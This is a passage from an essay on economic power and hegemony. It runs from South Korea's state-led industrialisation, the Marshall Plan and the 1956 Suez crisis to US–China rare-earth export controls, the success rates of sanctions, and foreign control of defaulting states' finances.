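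The United States gave South Korea and Taiwan a lot of help because both faced communist rivals. In the 1950s, its aid paid for most of South Korea's imports and over a third of Taiwan's investment. The United States also let both countries sell freely in its market while they protected their own, and in 1970 it bought nearly half of South Korea's exports.

### Testing South Korea's heavy-industry drive

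*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) provides the best evidence against the long-standing view that South Korea grew in spite of its industrial policy. It studies the government's push into steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals between 1973 and 1979. President Park Chung-hee launched the programme for military reasons. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that America's Asian allies would have to provide more of their own defence, and South Korea had no arms industry. About half of all domestic credit was subsidised loans, at interest rates averaging five percentage points below normal. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successors dismantled the programme.

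Lane compared the growth of targeted and other industries from a baseline of 1972. If steel output tripled while shoe output doubled, the estimated gain from the policy would be 50 per cent, because steel output would be half as large again as if it had grown like shoe output. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. Lane found that their output had moved together from 1967 to 1972. Foreign lenders had also expected heavy industry to fail, so the government was probably not just choosing industries that everyone expected to succeed.

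| Average effect on targeted industries, relative to others | |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Output per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |

The gain in output is still large, at about 77 per cent, when measured with broader industry categories, which allow the data to start in 1967 instead of 1970. The other industries did not shrink, and those that used a lot of steel or chemicals also grew faster. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little.

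The effect on exports took longer. Economists say a country has a comparative advantage in a product when that product makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of the world's. The drive raised a targeted product's chance of meeting this test by about 11 percentage points, and much of the increase came after 1979. Lane found a similar pattern when he compared the targeted industries with the same industries in other countries. The government had wanted heavy industry to supply half of exports by 1980, and the share passed half by 1983.

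Lane did not measure what the programme cost, or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. His results also cannot explain all of South Korea's rise, because the country was already exporting successfully before 1973 under incentives that treated all industries much alike. But they do show that a government could create industries that its foreign creditors thought it should not build.

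### Why Brazil stalled

Brazil also tried to industrialise, but mainly by import substitution, which means using high tariffs to help replace imports with goods made at home. This worked for decades, as foreign companies built car factories in the 1950s and the economy boomed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But according to the World Economic Forum, Brazil has made practically no further progress since the 1970s in closing its income gap with the United States.

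Import substitution was only part of the reason for Brazil's debt crisis in 1982. The country had also borrowed heavily after the oil shocks of the 1970s. South Korea was also one of the developing world's largest debtors at the time, but it kept paying. Its exports were about a third of its national income, against roughly a tenth in Brazil, so it could earn the dollars it owed. Brazilian carmakers had a large protected market at home and faced less pressure to sell abroad.

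Prebisch himself had warned that indiscriminately protecting industries that could replace imports might lower productivity, and that neighbouring countries were wasting effort by building the same factories. But he doubted that exports could again drive Latin America's growth as they had before the Depression. South Korea's manufactured exports suggest that he gave up on export-led growth too soon.

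### What the escapes prove

These cases contradict Frank's version of the theory. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly while relying heavily on American and Japanese markets, and several countries became rich after integrating with western Europe. The cases fit Prebisch's view better, since both East Asian countries followed his central advice to industrialise.

Wallerstein's theory is harder to refute because he expected a few countries to rise. In a 1974 essay he called one route "promotion by invitation", in which a country moves up with the help of richer powers. South Korea fits that description, but almost any success would fit one of his routes, so his theory is as hard to prove wrong as Gallagher and Robinson's formula. A better test is whether the bottom layer is shrinking. The share of economies that the World Bank classes as low-income has fallen from 30 to 11 per cent since 1987.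 That seems to count against Wallerstein, but his layers are relative, so a country could rise above the bank's absolute threshold and still be in his bottom layer.

That leaves the question of whether escaping dependence needs a capable state, a patron's permission, or both. The World Bank stresses domestic causes, crediting the countries that rose quickly with disciplining powerful incumbents, rewarding merit and using crises to change policy. American support was not sufficient, because the Philippines and South Vietnam had plenty of it and did not get rich. But even skilled administrators could not have sold Korean shirts in the United States if its market had been closed. In 1971 the United States made South Korea and Taiwan limit their textile exports, which showed that it could narrow their access when it chose.

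Market access probably mattered more than patronage. Viet Nam fought a war against the United States and is not an American client, yet it reached upper-middle income in 2026, largely through exports that had grown by more than 15 per cent in each of the two previous years. Foreign companies make most of those exports, which fits the pattern Cardoso described.

South Korea remained dependent in some respects even after it grew rich. An American general had peacetime operational control of its armed forces until 1994, when it was already a major industrial power. It had more freedom in economic policy. In 1969 the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank of the United States blocked its plan for a large steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". But South Korea had another lender, which Argentina had lacked in the 1890s.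 It built the mill with Japanese money, some of it from a 1965 settlement that followed Japan's colonial rule.

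## The view that lasting dominance rests on consent

South Korea and Taiwan wanted American protection and access to the American market, as did most western European governments after 1945. In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". He argued that the United States expanded its influence further than the Soviet Union did in those years, and that in western Europe it did so largely because governments there asked it to.

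The word "empire" fits dominance based on consent poorly if an empire requires control. Political scientists more often speak of hegemony, in which one state leads an international order partly with the consent of others. Those who stress consent believe such leadership lasts longer than control by force and costs less to maintain.

### Who did the inviting

In late 1945 Britain negotiated a loan of $3.75 billion from the United States, and in February 1947 it told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey against communist pressure. Its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, then spent much of 1948 seeking an American military guarantee. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, asked Washington for military cooperation in March 1948. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact with Britain and France that month, but the Belgian prime minister,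 Paul-Henri Spaak, saw little practical value in such a pact without the Americans.

Norway at first hoped to stay out of both camps and was lukewarm about American aid. It changed course in early 1948, when the Soviet Union pressed Finland to sign a treaty and rumours reached Oslo that Norway would be next. The foreign minister, Halvard Lange, asked Britain and the United States what help Norway could expect if attacked. Bevin used the inquiry to press for an Atlantic alliance, and secret talks opened in Washington in March. Norway joined NATO in 1949 but refused to host foreign bases in peacetime. The United States accepted this, which suggests that a country inviting American protection could set conditions.

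Lundestad thought the Americans also had their own reasons for coming, including fear of communism. He claimed only that the invitations affected when they came and how far they committed themselves. The invitations came from governments, and many voters disagreed with them. Communists won more than a quarter of the French vote in 1946 and almost a fifth of the Italian vote.

In Italy the United States tried to secure a government that would invite American involvement. Before the election of April 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency secretly funded the Christian Democrats and their allies, and the American secretary of state, George Marshall, warned publicly that aid would stop if the communists won. The Christian Democrats took 48.5 per cent of the vote and the left-wing alliance 31 per cent. The margin was so wide that the money probably did not decide the result. But Washington was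 clearly unwilling to leave the choice to Italian voters, so Italy is much weaker evidence of consent than Norway.

### What the Marshall Plan bought

Marshall had offered the aid in a speech in June 1947 and left the Europeans to draw up a joint programme. Sixteen countries did so, and West Germany joined later. The United States provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, roughly nine-tenths of it as grants. Each year the aid came to a little over 1 per cent of American national income and, on average, between 2 and 3 per cent of the recipients'.

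| Recipient | Approximate aid, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2 |
| France | 2.7 |
| Italy | 1.5 |
| West Germany | 1.4 |
| Netherlands | 1.1 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 0.6 |
| Norway | 0.25 |

In return, governments promised to stabilise their currencies, balance their budgets and lower barriers to trade with one another. They also had to set aside local currency equal in value to the grants. If France received $10 million of American wheat, for example, French bakers paid for it in francs, which the government put into an account that it could spend only with American agreement. The Americans often used this power lightly. Britain put most of its account towards paying off government debt, and it resisted American plans for European economic union throughout.

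The United States put more pressure on the Netherlands. When Dutch forces renewed their war against the Indonesian republic in December 1948, Washington suspended the aid meant for the Dutch East Indies, and some senators wanted to stop aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch gave up sovereignty over most of the colony a year later, though guerrilla resistance and pressure from the United Nations had also pushed them to do so.

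The economic historian Alan Milward doubted in a 1984 book that Marshall aid had rescued western Europe. Production was already recovering in 1947, and he thought governments were short of dollars because they were importing so much machinery for that recovery. Most could have kept buying the machinery without aid if they had imported less food and other goods, although France and the Netherlands would have found this hardest. The economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen agreed that the aid did little directly for investment, but thought its conditions mattered more because they tipped governments towards markets and away from controls.

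If Milward was right, most governments had an alternative, though an unpopular one, so the invitation was freer than it looks. In that case, the United States also could not have dictated much by threatening to stop the aid.

Most of what the United States provided in return for consent came later, in the form of soldiers. By the mid-1950s it had more than 400,000 troops in Europe, or roughly one for every 700 inhabitants. Britain had kept one for every 450 in Upper Burma in 1890, so dominance by consent still involved a large garrison. But the American troops were there to deter the Soviet Union and did not have to fight the local population, while local governments paid for their own police and administration.

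### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a great war should be willing to limit its own power. He writes that the winner can dominate the other states, abandon them or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. Weaker states will join that order only if they expect the leading state not to dominate or abandon them. It reassures them by working through institutions that limit how it can use its power. In return, they accept rules that suit it and that may outlast its advantage. A democracy can make such promises more easily because foreigners can follow its debates and lobby its politicians.

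Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, distinguishes three kinds of hegemonic order. The first rests on coercion, and he calls it in effect an informal empire. In the second, the leading state provides services such as protection and market access, and other states find these worth the risk of being dominated. In the third, institutions and rules restrain the leading state, and he thought the American order had come to resemble this kind.

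The historian Charles Maier used the phrase "consensual hegemony" and paid more attention to what happened inside European countries. In the account he began in *The politics of productivity* (Maier 1977), American officials hoped that economic growth would settle the quarrels between workers and owners, as they believed it had at home. If output rose fast enough, wages and profits could rise together. Employers and moderate trade unions therefore had their own reasons to support the American programme, much as Argentina's landowners had supported British trade.

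A simple calculation shows how consent can save the cost of enforcement. Suppose that a government would lose its protection and market access by refusing a demand. It will comply without any further threat if

*pS* + *M* ≥ *D*,

where *S* is the value of being defended, *p* the chance that the protector would really come, *M* the value of market access and *D* the cost of complying. As an invented example, let *S* be 10, *p* 0.6, *M* 2 and *D* 5. The benefits are worth 8, so the government complies. If it comes to believe that the chance of being defended is only 0.2, the benefits fall to 4, and the protector has to add a threat worth at least 1. If the protector also raises its demand to 9, the threat has to be worth at least 5. Giving the weaker state a say in decisions works on the other side of the formula, since it can get the most costly demands changed before anyone makes them.

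Ikenberry's main evidence is that the order survived the Soviet collapse. Balance-of-power theorists had expected Europe and Japan to turn against the United States once they no longer needed protection from Moscow, but they did not. Europe and Japan may simply have judged the United States too strong to oppose, however, as the political scientist William Wohlforth argued. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller doubted Ikenberry's claim that institutions such as NATO bind states together. Reich and Lebow (2017) went further in *Influence and Hegemony*, arguing that American hegemony had been short-lived, if it existed at all, and that the United States had often threatened the order it was supposed to uphold.

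### Suez, 1956

A protector can also use the benefits it provides against the state that depends on them, as Britain discovered in 1956. On 26 July, Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France began planning with Israel to retake the canal by force, but the United States opposed them.

Britain's weak point was its currency. It had fixed the pound at $2.80, so when traders sold pounds, the Bank of England had to spend dollars to buy them. Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that the Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it believed markets would expect a devaluation if the total fell below that. Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, sounded out the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, in September. Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan went home confident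 of American help.

Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and Britain and France began their attack two days later. On 2 November the UN General Assembly overwhelmingly backed an American resolution for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Sales of the pound accelerated. eoinaldo, in *A War on Two Fronts*, puts the loss of reserves at $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November, which left Britain with $1,965 million at the end of that month. By several accounts, Macmillan told the cabinet on 6 November that about $280 million had gone in a week, roughly three times the true amount. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire that day.

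Macmillan expected this to be enough, but Washington wanted the troops out of Egypt. It would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and it held back emergency oil supplies while the canal was blocked. Humphrey answered British appeals by saying that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Britain had to publish its November losses on 4 December, which would reveal that its reserves had fallen below $2 billion.

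On 3 December the government announced that it would withdraw by 22 December. Humphrey had been insisting that the IMF could not afford a large rescue. That same day he astonished the British by proposing that they draw $561 million at once and arrange another $739 million in standby credit, for a total of $1.3 billion. The IMF's board approved the request, with only Egypt abstaining, and the run on the pound ended.

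Without using force, and at almost no cost since the IMF's money was a loan, the United States had made Britain, a nuclear-armed ally, abandon a war. It controlled this one decision, but the method depended on Britain's determination to hold the pound at $2.80. Britain could have let the currency fall, which would have made imports more expensive and damaged sterling's international role, though it would still have been short of oil. France had arranged IMF credit in October, before the invasion, and was under less financial pressure. It withdrew mainly because it could not carry on without Britain.

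Suez is awkward for the view that American leadership rested on consent alone. But the United States was enforcing a resolution that most of the world supported, and it restored Britain's credit afterwards. British governments concluded that they should never again diverge so far from American policy, and later bought American missiles to carry their nuclear warheads. French leaders wanted their own nuclear weapons and closer ties with West Germany.

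### When the hosts have second thoughts

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country, which they did by the spring of 1967. When Hungary had tried to leave the Soviet Union's alliance during the Suez crisis, Soviet tanks had crushed its government. This contrast is probably the best evidence for Lundestad's view, because France could withdraw its invitation and suffered little for it. France also stayed in NATO, and American troops in neighboring West Germany continued to protect it.

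Since 2025 the United States has been changing the terms of its relationship with the allies it protects. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the deal by saying it was about security and Ukraine as well as trade. The EU's economy is comparable in size to that of the United States, and it might have held out for better terms if it had not relied on the Americans for defence.

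The EU then took almost a year to carry out its side of the deal, partly because President Donald Trump was threatening to take Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. Its member states gave final approval in June 2026, just before a deadline set by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). Under safeguards they had added, the European Commission can suspend the concessions if American tariffs stay above 15 per cent, as The Express Tribune's *European Parliament approves long-delayed EU-US trade agreement* (2026) reported, and the concessions expire at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews them. By late November the Commission was again telling Washington to respect the 15 per cent limit, according to Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026).

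Greenland is a clearer test, because the United States demanded something it had largely been given already. A 1951 agreement allowed it wide military access to the island. The United States once had about 50 bases there and now has one, according to Fortune (2026), which quoted a researcher named Olesen as saying that Denmark and Greenland had usually treated American requests with "a lot of goodwill". But Trump wanted to own the island. In January 2026 he threatened European countries with higher tariffs over the issue, and several of them sent soldiers to Greenland for an exercise. He dropped the threat after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte. A White House spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States would achieve all its goals there "at very little cost, forever".

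The agreement the three governments signed in September gave Trump much less than ownership. It reaffirmed Danish sovereignty, barred countries outside NATO from building military installations unless the parties agreed otherwise, and had no end date, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026). Percival (2026), in *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*, adds that the United States may expand its existing base and set up two new defence areas, but must negotiate any further bases. Denmark's parliament approved the agreement by 109 votes to none. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, told critics who wanted rent for the bases that "we receive our payment in the form of protection".

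If Olesen is right about Danish goodwill, Trump could probably have got most of this by asking. The threats delayed a trade deal that favoured the United States, and Denmark's foreign minister welcomed the agreement but spoke of "a significant task of rebuilding" relations. Denmark and Greenland also signed a defence pact with Canada, according to DefenseMirror's *Denmark Signs Defense Cooperation Agreement with Canada, Greenland* (2026).

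European governments have still not withdrawn the invitation. An *Agreement on defense cooperation* (2023) between Denmark and the United States took effect in July 2025, months after Trump had renewed his claim to Greenland. In June 2025, NATO members promised to raise their defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Trump had demanded that figure, but the extra forces would also make Europe less dependent on him. For now, most European governments are more afraid of American troops leaving than of them staying. When reporters asked Trump in November 2026 about reducing troop numbers, he complained that Europe had not helped him over Iran, but said that getting Greenland had made him "feel a little bit differently".

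## The view that control of network hubs gives power to coerce

In 1956 the United States could make Britain leave Egypt because Britain needed dollars and had nowhere else to borrow them. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman had traced such power to a government's ability to stop trade that its partner would find hard to replace.

His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. During the Depression, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia had few buyers for their grain and tobacco. Germany bought these goods, often above the world price, but paid in marks that the sellers could spend only in Germany. By 1938 Germany took 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. The high prices strengthened Germany's hold, because farmers had more to lose if the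 sales stopped. Exporters also had reason to press their governments to stay on good terms with Berlin, much as Robinson's collaborating elites did with London.

Trade did not get Germany everything it wanted. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had joined the German alliance by March 1941, but German troops were already in Romania and entered Bulgaria as it signed. Yugoslavia also depended on the German market, but army officers overthrew its government two days after it joined the alliance, and Germany invaded.

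### Who would lose more

Suppose that country B's exports to country A equal 12 per cent of B's national income, and that the same trade equals 0.3 per cent of A's. If A stops buying, B at first loses up to 40 times as much as A, relative to income. If B can sell a share *s* of the goods to somebody else, the ratio becomes

12(1 − *s*) / 0.3 = 40(1 − *s*).

| Share of lost sales that B makes elsewhere | B's loss, as % of its income | B's loss relative to A's |
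|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 40 times |
| Half | 6 | 20 times |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 10 times |
| Nine-tenths | 1.2 | 4 times |
| 97.5% | 0.3 | Equal |

The starting ratio of 40 is A's income divided by B's, because both percentages describe the same sum of money. It would still be 40 if B sold A very little, so it does not show how much B depends on the trade. A's power comes from the size of B's loss, 12 per cent of its income, and from the time B needs to find other buyers. A can improve its position by finding other suppliers. If it replaces half of what it bought from B, its own loss halves and every ratio in the table doubles.

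Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), described asymmetric interdependence, in which both sides need a relationship but one would suffer much less from losing it. They distinguished a country's sensitivity, the harm it suffers before it changes its policies, from its vulnerability, the harm it still suffers afterwards. B's sensitivity is 12 per cent, but if it can find other buyers for nine-tenths of the goods, its vulnerability is only 1.2 per cent.

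A country can be very sensitive but hardly vulnerable. Fishman (2026) gives the example of medical masks in *How to Fight an Economic War*. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China restricted exports, American shops ran out. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of the most protective kind.

### Watching and closing a hub

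Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly considered countries in pairs. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked instead at the networks through which many countries trade and pay one another. They called the use of such networks for coercion "weaponized interdependence". In *Choke Points*, Farrell and Newman point out that many of these networks run through a few hubs, though they may look decentralised. For example, SWIFT, a single organisation in Belgium owned jointly by thousands of banks, relays most of the messages by which banks tell each other to move money.

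A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In Krugman's interview *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026), Farrell says the idea grew out of their earlier work on SWIFT and privacy disputes between the United States and the European Union.

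The United States has used SWIFT both to gather information and to cut off foreign banks. After the attacks of September 2001, its Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, where American subpoenas could reach it. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks. The European Union had ordered it to, and the American Congress was preparing penalties in case it did not.

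Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. A European oil embargo and American threats against Iran's customers probably contributed more to this than cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT did. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges and almost all of its enriched uranium, after refusing such limits for years. The United States in turn dropped its old demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

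In May 2018 President Trump abandoned the agreement and restored American sanctions. The European Union objected and forbade European companies to obey them, but SWIFT still suspended Iranian banks again that November. The suspension is good evidence of the extent of American power over the hub, though much weaker evidence of power over Iran, which began to break the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to near weapons grade by 2021.

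The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, so in the end sanctions did not let the Americans avoid using force. Iran then used a chokepoint of its own. About 20 per cent of the world's oil and liquefied gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran frightened most tankers away by striking a few with cheap drones and missiles. Fishman reports that the United States, worried about oil prices, lifted its sanctions on some 140 million barrels of Iranian oil during the war.

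### What makes a chokepoint

Fishman, a sanctions specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that governments often mistake ordinary dependence for a chokepoint. In his account, a market is a chokepoint only if one country or a group of close allies holds nearly all of it, buyers have no quick substitute, and the country in control can inflict far more pain than it suffers.

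| Market | Who leads it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currency trades that involve the dollar | United States | Nearly 90% |
| AI chips | Nvidia, an American company | Over 85% |
| Refining of rare earths | China | About 90% |
| The world's imports | United States | About 13% |

American tariffs often fail to coerce, partly because a country that lost all its American buyers could still sell to nearly nine-tenths of the world market. In 2025 American tariffs cut deeply into Brazil's and China's sales to the United States, yet both countries set records for total exports.

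Coercion is harder when it hurts both countries to a similar degree, as with American tariffs on Canada. Canada sends over three-quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, but American refineries and carmakers also need Canadian supplies. One economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff would cost each American household about $700. Trump soon exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff actually in force was 3.1 per cent.

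Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, come closest to meeting all of Fishman's conditions. Manufacturers use them in small, powerful magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. A new mine typically takes nine years to start producing. China earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and their magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an American government estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States over $600 billion. That figure comes from a model, and no loss on that scale occurred when China restricted supplies in 2025. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the American loss would exceed China's earnings from these exports.

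China had to build this position. Most rare-earth mining still took place in the West in 1990, according to *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies (Teer, 2026). China subsidised its producers, tolerated poisoned valleys and artificial lakes of waste, and from 2008 banned the export of several key technologies. By one estimate in the study, state support came to between $9 billion and $10 billion from 2010 to 2019, less than the United States paid for its newest aircraft carrier.

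### The rare-earth confrontation

China and the United States had been answering each other's restrictions since 2023. After the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It later added graphite and antimony, then five more metals in February 2025, three days after Trump imposed a new tariff.

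On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China required licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Teer thinks China included every country partly because American companies could otherwise have bought through third countries, and because many of the parts they needed came from Japan and Europe anyway.

The effects came quickly. In May, Ford stopped an assembly line in Chicago for a week. It was short of magnets that normally cost perhaps a few dollars per $40,000 car, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *For Critical Minerals, Money Isn't the Problem. Commitment Is*. A survey by the European chamber of commerce in China, cited by Teer, found that the Chinese authorities had approved 19 of 141 licence requests by early September.

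The United States was negotiating within weeks. In Geneva in May it cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent, while China cut its own from 125 to 10. Setser notes in *Weaponizing Interdependence* that, besides using rare earths as leverage, China had closed its market to American goods and counted on farm states to complain to Washington.

The truce broke down in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to any company in which blacklisted firms held at least half of the shares. On 9 October China announced rules that would require a company outside China to get a Chinese licence before exporting a product to another foreign country, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. On the broadest reading, Volkswagen might have needed China's permission to ship a car from Germany to the United States.

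Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and lowered its tariffs again. China postponed its October rules for a year and suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Fishman adds that Washington began to ease its restrictions on selling Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China.

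China gave up less than it seemed to. The White House announced that China would in effect remove all the controls it had introduced since 2023. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that China never publicly promised this and kept the licences it had introduced in April. Chinese exports of most of the materials partly recovered in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, but remained well below normal. In early 2026 China also stopped selling certain materials to Japan because the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

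The truce with the United States has survived further quarrels. On 5 August 2026 China retaliated against several American organisations and, according to the Trivium China Podcast, unusually named the American measures it was responding to. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met three times during the year. But their governments have been renewing the truce for only a couple of months at a time. China's October rules are now suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that China's ban on selling gallium and similar materials to the United States remains suspended until 27 January.

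### How much China gained

American governments had been tightening controls on technology for about eight years, so without the Chinese threat it would be hard to explain why Washington dropped its ownership rule after a month. The reason for the change on AI chips is less clear. Some of Trump's officials already wanted to sell China more chips, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting China "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia also wanted the sales.

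China has probably gained a partial veto over new American restrictions, which is valuable but much less than control. The United States still keeps the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Congress is considering a ban on older ones. Fishman rejects the economist Adam Posen's argument that China can always answer an American measure with a stronger one. He recalls that in 2018 American export controls brought ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, close to collapse within weeks, and that it survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. Fishman thinks the United States has the means to win such a contest but retreats as soon as its markets fall.

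China's licences also produce a panopticon effect. To get one, foreign companies have had to provide production data, customers' names and sometimes photographs of sensitive parts such as drone motors. Chinese officials can therefore learn which weapons makers depend on which suppliers. The few companies with general licences, which cover repeated shipments, face a limit based on their past purchases. A company that bought 9,000 kilograms of magnets from 2023 to 2025 may buy 3,000 in 2026, and no more than 750 in any quarter. It can keep its factory running but can hardly build a reserve, so it will be just as exposed next year. In terms of the earlier example, China is trying to keep *s* close to zero.

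### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, contains the best-known count of sanctions. It judged 34 per cent of 204 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 at least partly successful. Sanctions worked in about half of the cases where the aim was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only a fifth of those meant to stop a military adventure.

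The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. In 1997 he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to the use or threat of force, and in eight more he found no evidence that the target had conceded what was asked. By his count, sanctions alone worked less than 5 per cent of the time.

These figures probably miss some successes. If a government gives way to a threat, no sanction is needed, and the case may not be counted. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that much successful economic coercion happens at this stage. Most of the sanctions in these studies also involved far less control of a market than China has over rare-earth refining. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how China's controls will fare, but they are a reason to doubt that cutting off ordinary trade or finance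 will change a government's most important policies.

The sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, including the freezing of its reserves, were among the strongest financial measures ever taken, yet Russia continued the war. Setser explains that Russia did not need foreign loans as long as somebody bought its oil.

### When everyone has chokepoints

Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. In 2025 the United States withdrew a standing permission that had let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and made them apply for annual licences instead. By the following August both were testing Chinese machines, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*. Neither had decided to use them on a large scale, but the American restriction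 had given a Chinese competitor a chance to sell to two of the world's biggest chipmakers.

Fishman describes a related dilemma. If the United States wants to deter China from attacking Taiwan, it should let China grow dependent on American chips and threaten to cut them off. If it wants to weaken China's armed forces beforehand, it should cut off the chips now, but then it has little left to threaten China with.

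China's chokepoint may last for some time. The American government has set aside $100 billion in lending authority for critical minerals, but rebuilding the supply chain could take a decade or more. A Pentagon rule that bans magnets with any Chinese content from American weapons takes effect on 1 January 2027, and defence contractors are asking for delays because no Western supplier can meet their needs.

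Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, raises a broader objection to the policies that his own theory helped to popularise. The essay introduces an article he wrote with Newman and Yeling Tan. They argue that governments now count their own chokepoints and their rivals', but give too little thought to what happens when everybody collects them at once. When one country tries to protect itself, others see a threat and respond in kind, which leaves them all less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma when it happens with weapons.

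Europe has many potential chokepoints. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Relearning the language of power* identifies 41 kinds of goods for which China gets over 80 per cent of its imports from Europe, and 67 for which the United States does. Farrell's example is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American pressure already stops it from selling these machines to China. If Congress bans sales of its older models to China too, China may retaliate by withholding rare earths, and Europe would suffer for a decision made in Washington.

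Even protection that threatens nobody, such as a stockpile of magnets, may not escape this dilemma, because the stockpile would weaken China's hold over its owner. China already denies licences to traders and importers it suspects of stockpiling.

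## Whether foreign creditors could control revenue without soldiers

Foreign creditors have less leverage than a supplier such as China, which can stop selling magnets to any company that displeases it. A government that stops paying its debts keeps the money it has already borrowed, so its creditors can threaten only to refuse the next loan. That threat was enough to make Argentina sell its state railways in the 1890s. In several other countries, foreigners went further and took control of tax revenue, but Argentina's case does not show whether lenders could have done that without the backing of armed governments.

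### What happened after a default

British investors who had lent to foreign governments formed the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders in 1868. It negotiated with governments that had defaulted, and published figures on their debts and taxes to warn off other lenders. It also tried to shut defaulters out of the Paris and Berlin markets, but lenders in different countries often failed to work together. Sometimes it asked the British government to intervene.

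Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, studied 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. After 12 defaults, foreign powers imposed a "supersanction", their term for military pressure or foreign control of the defaulter's finances. After six others, private creditors took over railways or land. The remaining 25 defaults led to neither.

Some supersanctions were short. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela at the end of 1902, and by February its president had agreed to arbitration. Others put foreigners in charge of a country's revenue for years, as in Serbia from 1895 and Greece from 1898. The average length was about 11 years, which understates how long such control lasted, because six arrangements were still running when the study's period ended.

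To see how investors reacted, Mitchener and Weidenmier compared yield spreads before and after. A spread is the yield on a country's bonds minus the yield on British government bonds, which investors considered safe. A smaller spread means investors thought the country was more likely to repay.

| Yield spread, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Greece | 16.9 | 7.6 |
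| Venezuela | 16.3 | 2.8 |
| Guatemala | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Ottoman Empire | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Nicaragua | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Egypt | 5.6 | 1.6 |

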